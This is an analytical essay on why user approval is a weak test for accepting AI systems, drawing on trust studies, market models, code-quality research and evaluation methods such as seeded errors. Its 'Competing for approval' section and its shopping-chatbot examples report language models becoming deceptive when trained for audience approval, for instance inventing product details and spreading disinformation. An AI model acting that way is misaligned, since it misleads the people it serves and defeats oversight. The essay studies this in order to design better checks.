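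Participants then had to choose between the helper and manual sorting for four items at a time, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for a mistake. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, although neither version of the helper had become less accurate. A pilot that changes how people work with a system could produce the same effect, and managers might wrongly conclude that the system had got worse.

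The final TOAST scores were almost uncorrelated with participants' reliance on the helper (−0.03). But Porter and Fealing measured reliance by how strongly each person's choices changed as the penalty rose, not by how often the person used the helper. Each person made at most 15 choices, with the penalties in random order, so the measure was probably noisy. Managers have no reason to expect from this result that people with high trust scores will rely on a system appropriately when mistakes have serious consequences, but the result doesn't show that trust and use are unrelated.

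A longer pilot may not solve this problem, because people can evidently settle on how much to rely on a system before they have seen enough to judge it. On average, participants settled into a steady pattern of reliance after about 15 of 49 single decisions, and 43% kept the same pattern throughout. After 15 decisions, the 90% version would typically have made only one or two mistakes.

### Fifteen minutes with a literature-review tool

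In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied CoSLR, a tool that helps researchers find, analyse and summarise the published studies on a question. The tool uses language models to draft search terms and reports, but the researcher must approve the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the final report. The 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried a simplified review for about 15 minutes and then completed a questionnaire.

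Participants rated usability 3.78 out of 5 on average. When asked how far they trusted the summaries and reports without additional human checking, 22 of the 63 chose 4 or 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 chose 1 or 2. For a random sample of this size, the uncertainty around the 35% who chose 4 or 5 would run from about 24% to 47%. However, the researchers recruited participants through a university portal, LinkedIn and email, so the sample was not random.

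On average, participants were more sceptical of unchecked output than of anything else in the main groups of questions. But a mandatory checkpoint protects a review only if the person checks the output, and about a third of participants seemed willing to accept it unchecked. The researchers point out that the fluency and speed that make a tool pleasant to use may also make people feel less need to check it. A good usability score is therefore poor evidence that human oversight will work.

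The study didn't measure whether the summaries were correct, so it can't show that those 22 people were wrong to trust them. It does show that they came to trust them this much after a trial far too short to establish that errors were rare. The study also didn't observe whether they would really skip the checks, and people often act differently from how they expect to. MITRE's *Failure to Launch* describes a simulated fire emergency in which 37 of 42 people kept following a guide robot that had got lost and passed obvious exits.

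The questions about time were even less suitable for an acceptance decision. About 76% of participants estimated that CoSLR saved at least a quarter of the time a traditional review takes, but none of them had completed a full review. The only possible answers were savings of under 25%, 25% to 50%, and over 50%, so participants could not report that the tool saved no time or slowed them down, as AI had slowed the programmers in METR's first trial. Those who trusted unchecked output more also tended to expect larger savings, which the researchers attribute partly to a general attitude towards AI. A company that used this questionnaire would get an apparently favourable result for almost any tool.

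### What users find that automated tests miss

Automated tests can miss problems that users notice immediately. The US security think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operation. One reason is that developers can test for the wrong thing. Razin and Alexander describe a system that performs a task with 93% accuracy, but the task is not the one its operator needs or thinks it is performing. If the developer has misunderstood the job, the developer's own tests will probably reflect the same misunderstanding.

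Code, for example, can pass every automated test and still duplicate a function that exists elsewhere in the project, or be so tangled that the next change takes days. The person who has to maintain it can often see these problems by reading it. Their approval is worth more than a general satisfaction score because they know the project and have to work with the code afterwards.

CoSLR's users also found problems that a check of its summaries might have missed. In their written comments, they asked for more sources, such as IEEE's engineering papers, more precise search terms, and clearer links between the report and the papers behind it. If the search misses an important study, the report's conclusion may be wrong even if every other sentence is accurate. An average usability score would not have shown these complaints.

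Such comments are valuable partly because someone can verify them. One search can confirm a complaint that the tool misses IEEE papers, whereas a rating of 4 out of 5 gives the tester nothing specific to check. A single valid complaint can prove that a fault exists, even though, as the sample-size calculations show, a tool can satisfy dozens of users and still be faulty.

Users can also object to a system that works. When UPS introduced software that planned delivery routes, drivers at first rejected it because they thought they knew better. According to MITRE, the software was more successful once it explained some of its suggestions. The drivers may have known about obstacles that the software ignored, or they may have been wrong about which route was faster. Their later acceptance doesn't show who was right, because explanations can increase acceptance without improving the routes. UPS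 would need to compare delivery times or distances to find out.

User testing is most useful while developers can still change the system cheaply. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing calibrated trust and human-machine teamwork during development to avoid costly rework. By the final acceptance test, the customer may already have spent most of the budget. Razin and Alexander note that leaders often feel pressure to make a programme succeed and may commit more resources after repeated failures instead of abandoning it. A manager under that pressure has a reason to accept the system even if the users' objections are sound.

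## Whether later use and competition correct the mistake

A confidence gate might not need to be accurate if the market corrects its mistakes. People who use a system every day see far more of its work than testers do. If it keeps failing them, they can cancel, warn others and move to a competitor. A developer that depends on renewals would then lose money by releasing a charming but unreliable system, so it would have reason to build a reliable one even if no test required it. Restaurants mostly work this way. One that serves bad food tends to lose its regulars, even though nobody tests the food before it is served.

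The best argument for letting user confidence decide is probably that later use and competition will correct mistakes. The argument holds only if users notice failures, trace them to the system and can easily switch to something better. Suppose users notice 30% of a chatbot's errors, trace half of those to the chatbot, and leave after one in ten of the errors they trace. Only 1.5% of errors then lead a customer to leave. If a customer is worth $200 in future profit, the average error costs the developer $3, even if it costs the user $1,000 in tax. Renewals alone give the developer no reason to spend more than $3 to prevent it.

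Tracing a failure can be hard even for a company with full records. On 5 March 2026, Amazon's shop and app were down for about six hours, an outage the company attributed to a software deployment. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Press accounts blamed AI for this and other incidents, and Amazon twice published corrections. It said that none of the March incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Even on Amazon's account, one could blame the tool, the wiki or the engineer, and customers could see only that something had gone wrong.

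Switching can also be hard. An employee may have no other approved tool, and some users were attached enough to GPT-4o to campaign for its return. Switching doesn't help much if every competitor has trained its systems on the same kind of approval.

### Quality that buyers cannot judge

Economists classify goods by when the buyer learns their quality. A shopper can judge a shirt's colour before buying it, but can judge a meal's taste only after eating it. With a *credence good*, the buyer can't judge the quality even after use. A mechanic replaces a part, the car runs, and the owner never learns whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

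A chatbot can supply the last two kinds. Someone might renew a subscription because the chatbot writes programs that work, while also relying on its incorrect translations into a language they can't read.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) uses a standard model of credence goods, in which an expert knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't. The expert can sell a cheap treatment that doesn't solve the problem, sell an unnecessarily expensive one, or charge for work not done. With no rules, the model predicts that competition keeps prices low but doesn't make the service work, and that every customer still buys because a poor service is better than none. Predicted total market income is 12 in this case and 24 if experts are liable for solving the problem, although liable experts still overcharge.

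The model covers a single purchase, so it leaves out reputation. Reputation would help where customers can see that the problem remains, but not where they can't tell whether they needed the treatment. The model also assumes that experts are purely selfish. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) notes that people in laboratory markets can reach moderate levels of cooperation because some of them care about the other side, and some developers surely do too.

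Reliable systems may also disappear because buyers are suspicious. The economist George Akerlof described this effect in the used-car market in 1970. Suppose half the AI systems on sale are reliable, cost 8 to provide and are worth 10 to a buyer. The rest are unreliable, cost 2 and are worth 4. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 7. That is less than the 8 it costs to provide a reliable system, so the developers of reliable systems withdraw. Buyers then expect only unreliable systems and pay at most 4, although they would have paid 9 for one they knew was reliable.

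Users who are impressed by a system may wrongly believe that they can judge its quality, whereas Akerlof's buyers know that they can't. If users value a charming, unreliable system at 10 and pay that much, its developer earns 8 on each sale, while the developer of a reliable system earns 2. Sales don't collapse, so neither users nor developers get a warning that something is wrong. A warranty would help in an ordinary lemons market, but buyers can't claim on it if they don't recognise that a translation is wrong.

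### Why users stop checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when users can learn about a system by checking it, but each check lowers their payoff. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread because others copy them. In this model, trusting a system means checking it less often.

Developers build either safe systems, which cost more, or unsafe ones. "Safe" here means complying with safety requirements, but the same reasoning applies to reliability if it is costly to provide and users can see it only by checking. Each user interacts with one developer for a number of rounds and follows one of the five strategies listed in the table.

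Let b be the developer's benefit when a user adopts the system, c the extra cost of safety, v the penalty for an unsafe system and r the number of rounds. A safe developer whose system is in use averages b − c per round. An unsafe one averages b − v per round from users who always adopt, but only (b − v)/r from users who check, because those users leave after the first round.

The table gives the results for b = 4, c = 1, v = 0.5 and r = 10. Users gain 4 per round from a safe system, lose 0.8 from an unsafe one, and lose 0.5 for each check. Users who relax do so after three rounds and then check a quarter of the time.

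| User's strategy | User, safe system | Developer, safe system | User, unsafe system | Developer, unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4.00 | 3.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 |
| Never adopt | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round, stay away after an unsafe one | 3.50 | 3.00 | −0.58 | 0.35 |
| The same, but check less after repeated safe rounds | 3.76 | 3.00 | −0.58 | 0.35 |
| The same, but check less after repeated unsafe rounds | 3.50 | 3.00 | −0.32 | 0.35 |

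The unsafe developer does better than the safe one against users who always adopt (3.5 to 3), but far worse against users who check every round (0.35 to 3). If some users always adopt and the rest check every round, the unsafe strategy does better only when more than about 84% never check. One careful user in six is therefore enough to protect everyone else, which supports the argument that the market corrects the mistake.

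But this assumes that every check reveals an unsafe system. If a check reveals it only 30% of the time, an unsafe developer earns 1.13 from users who check every round, and a safe developer still earns more. At 3%, the unsafe developer earns 3.06, and a safe developer doesn't earn more even if every user checks every round. Faults that checks don't reveal weaken the market incentive for safety more than infrequent checking does.

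When developers are safe, users also have a reason to stop checking, since a user who checks every round gets 3.50 and one who never checks gets 4. Other users copy those who leave the checking to others, and once too few users check, a developer can gain by spending less on safety. A user who relaxes but still checks occasionally gives up only 0.24 and can still give developers some reason to stay safe.

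Bashir and colleagues simulated this process with a weaker penalty of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5. When checks cost little, all developers soon became safe. When a check cost 0.5, the population cycled: users relaxed, developers cut corners, users became vigilant and developers improved. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted without checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. Checking every round at that cost is worse for users than the harm from an unsafe system, so it isn't a sensible defence.

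Their mathematical analysis finds three simple long-run outcomes:

- Nobody adopts and developers are unsafe. This can last if unsafe systems leave users worse off than no system.
- Everyone adopts and developers are unsafe. This can last if unsafe systems still give users some benefit and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everyone adopts and developers are safe. This can last only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

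In the worked case, the good outcome can't last because the penalty is 0.5 and safety costs 1. Once everyone trusts the systems, any developer gains 0.5 by making its own unsafe. Raising the penalty above 1 makes the good outcome stable, but a population that starts elsewhere may still not reach it. Lower monitoring costs make that outcome more likely, so Bashir and colleagues recommend them along with meaningful penalties.

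The second outcome is the most worrying for a confidence gate. A chatbot that is wrong too often may still be more useful than no chatbot, so its users have no reason to leave unless they know of something better. The model can't show how much a better competitor would help, because each user deals with only one developer at a time. It also leaves out incidents that only some users can see.

### Competing for approval

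Competition may even make hidden faults worse if developers compete for people's immediate reactions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each chose between two messages. The researchers trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred.

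The table gives results for a second version of the training, in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The win rate compares each trained model with the same model before training, so 50% would mean no gain. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages, before and after | Relative change |
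|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements rose by 12% for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts rose by 16% for Qwen and 40% for Llama.

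The relative changes make some small effects look large. Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about four more pitches out of 1,024, and its win rate hardly moved. The paper's headline figures are also harder to interpret than they look, because they pair Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation under the simpler training method. Qwen's social media result is much stronger evidence, since deceptive posts nearly tripled and popularity clearly rose.

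The results also depend on the audience, and winning approval doesn't always require more deception. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic details such as age, income and education, the models again became more popular. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

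Like the simulated audience, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions. They chose them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, close to the model's win rate in the simulation. But they only said which description made them more likely to buy. Neither they nor the simulated audience received a product and found that the case wasn't silicone. The experiment therefore shows what competition rewards before people learn the truth, but not how much they would punish a misleading description afterwards. That punishment can be considerable, since shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment gave a misleading chatbot lower ratings once they learned what they had bought.

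### What happens to code after people accept it

If later use corrects mistakes anywhere, it should do so in software, because faulty code often fails visibly, version histories record who changed what, and a team can usually undo (*revert*) a bad change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer ordered developers to double their output with AI, measured by merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and most were still merged. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work did not rise. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers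 were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Programmers accepted about twice as many changes, and the share they regretted enough to undo didn't grow. Splitting the work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the increase in accepted changes, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

Checking fell sharply over the same period, however. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment dropped from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. This matters because a team can revert only the faults it notices:

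share reverted = share faulty × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults that the team reverts.

If 4% of changes are faulty and the team notices and reverts half of them, it reverts 2% of all changes. If 6% are faulty and the team notices and reverts only a third, it still reverts 2%. A flat revert rate is therefore consistent with steady quality, but also with more faults and less attention. He and colleagues warn that revert rates don't capture defects, incidents or maintenance problems, and that the company may have labelled mostly safer changes as AI-written.

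Human attention seems to be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote only 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. For other pull requests, the rate had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level. Success may have tempted people to check less, but cleaner code or better automated review would also reduce comments.

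Studies that look beyond reverts find faults that revert rates don't reveal. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmers at Google reverted AI-written C++ code about 0.9 times as often as human-written code. But the AI-written code had about 1.3 times as many findings from sanitizers, tools that catch errors such as misuse of memory while a program runs. Over a year, computing costs also grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for human-written functions, and memory use grew about 8% more.

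No user would cancel a service, and no programmer would revert a change, because one function used slightly more memory. Google could see the difference because it measures the resources each function uses. The comparison isn't a trial, and because it pools older and newer models, it may not describe the latest ones. In a separate test, specific feedback about the inefficient patterns reduced the relevant warnings by 11%, which suggests that developers can correct such faults once they measure them.

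Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects for about a year. Later changes replaced or removed lines written by AI agents about as often as lines written by people. The estimated revert rate was 42% higher for agents' lines, but the difference was too uncertain to interpret, with a confidence interval from 43% lower to 254% higher. The difference in bug fixes was clearer, with a 51% higher rate for agents' lines. Within 180 days, a bug fix had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

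These fixes partly support the market argument, because someone found the faults and repaired them. But people made more than half of the repairs, so the work fell largely on the projects' human maintainers and not on the companies that sold the agents. Projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review also tended to have a higher maintenance burden from agents' code, by about 6% for every ten percentage points. However, the project characteristics the researchers measured explained little of the overall variation in that burden.

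Results from other studies of merged code differ depending on what they measure. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which agents' pull requests more often needed a fix within 30 days. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), another study found that the most common reason people modified AI-generated files was to extend features, while for human-written files it was to fix bugs. People presumably find a file useful if they keep extending it, so later changes aren't necessarily a sign of poor quality.

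Mistakes can also take a long time to fix, or never be fixed. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automated checks on 302,600 AI-written changes in public projects and looked for the same problems in each project's latest version. Of the problems they could track, 22.7% were still there. Most of the problems they found concerned style or structure, and the study didn't compare AI-written code with human-written code, so it doesn't show that AI-written code is worse. But even an obvious mistake can remain for weeks. In one Intel project, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, which caused an error when the program ran, and this wasn't fixed for more than three weeks.

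In 2024, DORA, a research programme on software delivery, introduced a broader measure than reverts. Its *deployment rework rate* is the share of releases that a team didn't plan but made because of an incident in production. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) points out that this captures defects that don't make a release fail immediately. The measure would count an urgent repair that reverts miss, but it would not count a security weakness that nobody has exploited, because that causes no incident. Xia and Miller found that agents' changes introduced serious warnings of such weaknesses at 1.51 times the human rate per line.

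## How to build a gate that approval alone cannot open

Reverts, renewals and incident counts miss errors that nobody notices. An organisation can estimate how many errors its testers miss by planting some. It mixes outputs that it knows to be right or wrong into the test material, doesn't tell the testers which they are, and counts how many of each they approve.

Let h be the share of right outputs that testers approve and f the share of wrong ones, which is the false acceptance rate. If a system is right with probability q, testers will approve a share

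a = qh + (1 − q)f

of its outputs. Solving for q gives

q = (a − f)/(h − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The same algebra works for human testers.

The table compares two systems that are equally reliable but differ in how convincing they are.

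| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True reliability, q | 70% | 70% |
| Approval of right outputs, h | 90% | 95% |
| Approval of wrong outputs, f | 60% | 85% |
| Overall approval, a | 81% | 92% |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 22% | 28% |
| Error in q if measured approval is off by two points | 7 points | 20 points |

System B would score 11 points higher than System A on a confidence gate. The correction gives 70% for both, but it divides error in measured approval by h − f, which is 0.30 for System A and 0.10 for System B. The more convincing a system's wrong answers are, the less we can learn about its reliability from approval, and we can learn nothing if testers approve right and wrong outputs equally often.

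Errors in h and f have the same effect. Suppose testers rate 1,000 ordinary outputs, 100 known to be right and 100 known to be wrong. The 95% margin of error for reliability is then about 19 percentage points for System A and 40 for System B. If experts instead checked 200 randomly chosen outputs directly, the margin would be about 6 points.

An organisation that can establish the right answers for a random sample should therefore do so rather than rely on the correction. Where this is too expensive, seeded errors are useful, because changing a dose in a correct document takes minutes. They also show how often testers approve wrong outputs. If that rate is 85%, the testers shouldn't decide the release, whatever reliability the formula gives.

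Approval can still add some precision to a direct check. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a method that starts with an estimate from the audited sample and adjusts it using cheaper judgements. The less informative those judgements are, the smaller the adjustment and the closer the estimate stays to the audit result.

### Choosing the seeded errors

Seeded errors should resemble the system's own mistakes. If an organisation plants obvious mistakes in System A's outputs, testers might approve only 20% of them, although they approve 60% of its real errors. The formula would then give System A a reliability of 87% instead of 70%.

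*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports tests in which AI reviewers looked for errors planted in scientific papers. Most caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. Three of the stronger systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest ones, and the weakest missed most errors of every kind. Human testers probably also find blatant errors easier to catch.

The best source of seeded errors is a file of mistakes the system has made. But the file contains only mistakes that someone found, so f will probably still be somewhat too low. The file should include omissions, which are easy to overlook. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

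Deliberate omissions are also hard to create. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove facts completely from notes of medical consultations. Of 126 attempts, 71 passed their checks. Most of the rest failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

The organisation has to measure h and f separately for each system. If it used System A's rates for System B, the formula would give a reliability of 107%. That is obviously wrong, but a smaller mismatch could produce a wrong figure that looks plausible. Fiedler found a real case using biology questions from a standard test set. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than another, but the AI judges' raw grades put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge. Using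 separate rates avoided this confident error, but gave intervals too wide to be useful.

A new version of the same system also needs new measurements, since approval training raised false acceptance in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

Too few known errors can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a test with only three known errors for one film catalogue. Three of four corrected error rates came out below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting two conditions separately shrank the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2. With 48 known cases per condition, the researchers couldn't rule out a difference of zero.

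Unanimous approval doesn't help either, because the formula then gives 100% or more whatever the truth is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reported no defects where human reviewers had confirmed 23.

Seeding many errors can also change how carefully testers work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check figures in briefs that another model had drafted from company filings. When the reviewer knew the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment used one AI model, but people who expect many errors probably also look harder. Seeded errors should therefore be rare. If 5% of outputs contain one, measuring f with 100 seeded errors takes 2,000 outputs.

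The organisation must also remove every seeded error before anyone acts on the material. A vendor that learns which errors are in use can train its system to avoid them, so the organisation should keep their content secret and change it between tests.

### Separate minimum marks

Suppose a company ranks systems by the average of their reliability and approval. One system is right 60% of the time and has 96% approval, for a score of 78. Another is right 82% of the time and has 70% approval, for a score of 76. The less reliable system wins because its higher approval outweighs its lower reliability. If the company instead requires at least 80% reliability and at least 60% approval, only the second system passes, and the first can't pass by becoming more popular.

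Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose the same principle for permission to deploy AI in areas such as medicine and credit. They list six conditions, including independent checks and monitoring after release, and record whether a deployment meets each one. With 1 for a condition that the deployment meets and 0 for one that it doesn't, the overall result is

min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆).

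If even one condition is missing, the system may not be deployed, however strong the others are. An evaluator may report a weighted average alongside the separate results, but must never use it to replace them.

In the earlier example of ten candidates whose appeal varied twice as much as their reliability, choosing the most approved gave an expected reliability 0.69 above average. If the developer first removes every candidate of below-average reliability, the expected reliability of the most approved remaining candidate rises to about 1.0 above average, while its expected appeal falls from 2.75 above average to about 2.1. This assumes that the developer can tell which candidates are below average in reliability.

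Comparing the time spent checking with the time lost to errors can help an organisation decide how high the reliability mark should be. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes of checking on average and repairing it takes ten, while the organisation loses 600 minutes to a missed error. Early in the check, each minute has about a one-in-five chance of finding an error if there is one, and finding it saves 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worth the time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts (5/590) contain an error.

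A system with an error rate below the limit could be used without anyone checking each output, while a less reliable one might still qualify as an assistant whose work people check. Lijo calculates that an organisation must audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit.

The lower end of the confidence interval for a system's reliability should meet the required mark. A system that answers 17 of 20 questions correctly scores 85%, but its true reliability could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%. Important types of task also need their own marks, or good results on common questions will hide bad results on rare ones.

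Requiring minimum test scores takes expert time and may exclude a popular system that would have done more good than harm. If the vendor chooses the questions, it could define the task narrowly enough to pass and then advertise the system for much broader use, so the buyer should base the test on its own work.

### Vetoes and repeated attempts

Some faults should stop a release even if every average score is good. At a hospital, for example, a pharmacist who finds that a system confuses two drugs should be able to block its release without persuading a majority of testers. The pharmacist can show the fault to others, who can reproduce it.

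A vague doubt is harder to handle than a reproducible fault. OpenAI's expert testers felt that the April 2025 model was slightly off, but couldn't point to a measured failure. A sensible rule might block the release for any reproducible serious fault until the developer fixes it, and require another test for an unexplained doubt. The organisation should record how each doubt turns out so that it can learn whose doubts tend to be right.

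Konrad and colleagues recommend that evaluators judge only the kinds of failure they are competent to detect. They also want organisations to report disagreements instead of averaging them away, and to keep minority reports under their authors' names. A named institution still makes the final decision, and it may decline a deployment even when all the conditions are met.

Too many vetoes would stop good systems. If each of five reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of good systems, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will object to 23% of them. A veto holder may also be protecting a rival product or a familiar way of working. Requiring evidence for each veto reduces both problems. A manager who wants to launch could instead appoint reviewers who never object, so someone outside the product team should choose the reviewers.

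The organisation should write down its criteria before it sees any results, including the minimum scores, the test material, the number of testers and who decides. Otherwise, a manager can always find some measure on which the preferred system did well. The plan should also limit the number of attempts, since a bad system will eventually pass by luck if it is tested enough times. A developer can evade this limit by renaming the product for each attempt, so the count should cover all closely related versions.

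The final estimate should come from new testers and questions, because the scores used to pick a winner overstate its performance. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes the judges' error rates for each system, with confidence intervals, and whether the published score includes a correction. When those error rates are high, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of choosing the most favourable estimate.

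### Getting better information from approval

Approval is more informative when testers see fewer irrelevant cues. In a blind comparison, testers don't know which company made each system, and each answer appears on the left or right at random. This removes the effects of brand and position, but not of length, layout or tone.

To reduce those effects, an editor can make both answers similar in length and format before the testers see them. If System B wins 60% of comparisons with the original answers but only 50% with the edited ones, its lead probably came from presentation.

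Editing the systems' answers to match each other costs money and may introduce mistakes or remove a useful explanation. Testers also no longer judge what users will receive. The organisation could use the original answers to check whether a system reaches the minimum approval mark, and the edited ones to compare systems. Edited answers can still agree with a user who is wrong, so the edited test should also include questions in which the tester states something false.

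#### Judgement after the outcome

Asking people to rate advice after they know how it turned out can change the result of a comparison. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, buyers first gave the misleading chatbot and the more truthful one almost the same ratings, but rated the truthful one more than a point higher once they knew what they had bought.

A test with about 25 shoppers per chatbot would have an 80% chance of detecting a lead that large in later ratings. The first ratings favoured the misleading chatbot by 0.05 points, and detecting that gap would take more than 6,000 shoppers per chatbot.

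Liang and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a rater who hasn't yet seen the outcome must guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by exaggerating. After the outcome, the chatbot's words have much less effect because the buyer knows whether the television has 8K resolution. First ratings correlated significantly with how much the shopper really benefited when the chatbot was truthful, but not when it was misleading.

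Some outcomes take too long to wait for. Liang and colleagues trained the truthful chatbot on outcomes that a language model had simulated. They argue that even an imperfect simulation can help, provided the chatbot's claims don't affect it. But a simulation can't reveal a danger that its model leaves out. A pilot of a pension adviser could use simulated retirements to catch obvious arithmetic mistakes, but not to prove that the advice will work.

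Delayed ratings also miss people who leave before the outcome. They may be the people the system served worst, so the organisation should count them and try to find out why they left. Even people who stay may not learn the full outcome. In the shopping experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would not have found out. A system judged by delayed ratings could therefore get better ratings by steering people towards choices whose failures are hard to see.

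#### Time and reasons to check

Testers also need time to find errors. Lijo uses a model from search theory in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, a tester finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 95% in fifteen. If the system links each claim to its source and this halves κ, five minutes is enough to find 86%. Making outputs easier to check can therefore be as effective as doubling the time. But the model assumes that a tester who looks long enough will recognise the error. Wen and colleagues' readers used all their time and still accepted many well-argued wrong answers.

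Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. In experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters without AI help were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus also did not significantly improve the accuracy of raters with AI help or reduce their over-reliance on it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that bonuses did reduce reliance on AI, but some participants exploited the scheme. They chose to solve a task themselves, but then copied the AI's answer and collected the bonus. This was most common when the bonus didn't depend on how confident the AI was. An organisation would probably do better to pay for the time checking takes and ask for evidence of the check, such as the line in a contract that confirms a claim.

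Interrupting testers can help when they trust a system too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed cases with a simulated AI assistant. When the doctors' first opinion differed from the assistant's wrong diagnosis, they switched to the wrong diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower.

Some participants then saw reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, but only when they had rated their trust above 8 out of 10. This reduced over-reliance in those high-trust cases by 10% to 23%, both for the doctors and for lay people answering science questions. A forced ten-second pause also helped on the science questions. Showing the objections every time worked less well, and with an overconfident assistant it left highly trusting people worse off than showing none.

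Each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people. The method also required asking people about their trust after every decision, because the researchers couldn't reliably infer it from behaviour.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which making people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance, but the most effective designs were also the most frustrating. A gate based on user confidence would tend to reject those designs. An organisation that needs them should judge them by how many of the AI's errors people accept, and use approval only to check that people will still work with the system.

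Pauses used only in a test make testers better at judging a system, but they don't show how many errors people will catch without pauses. If the released product has none, the organisation needs to measure f again under ordinary working conditions.

### Limited permission and staged release

A good test result applies only to the kind of work tested. Konrad and colleagues therefore argue that permission should cover a particular use of a model, not the model in general. The same model might be acceptable for drafting routine letters but not for diagnosing patients without a doctor. They cite an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer to a problem beyond the AI's abilities.

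Their six conditions for a deployment are:

- It has a defined area of use, and the operator measures how many real requests fall inside it.
- Someone independent can check the outputs.
- The operator monitors for failures and changes in performance.
- A named party is responsible.
- People affected by a decision can obtain reasons and appeal.
- The operator has set out in advance when and how it will restrict or withdraw the system.

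The first condition would expose a common problem with pilots. If a company approves a chatbot for questions about holidays and pay, but 30% of real requests are for medical or legal advice, the acceptance test didn't cover those requests. The company can block them, send them to a person or test the system on them too.

Existing rules often cover some of these conditions and neglect others. AI medical devices must pass a demanding gate to be approved in the US. But according to a review that Konrad and colleagues cite, only 62 of 692 approved devices, or 9%, had a document describing a prospective study after release. Such a study could show whether a device keeps working.

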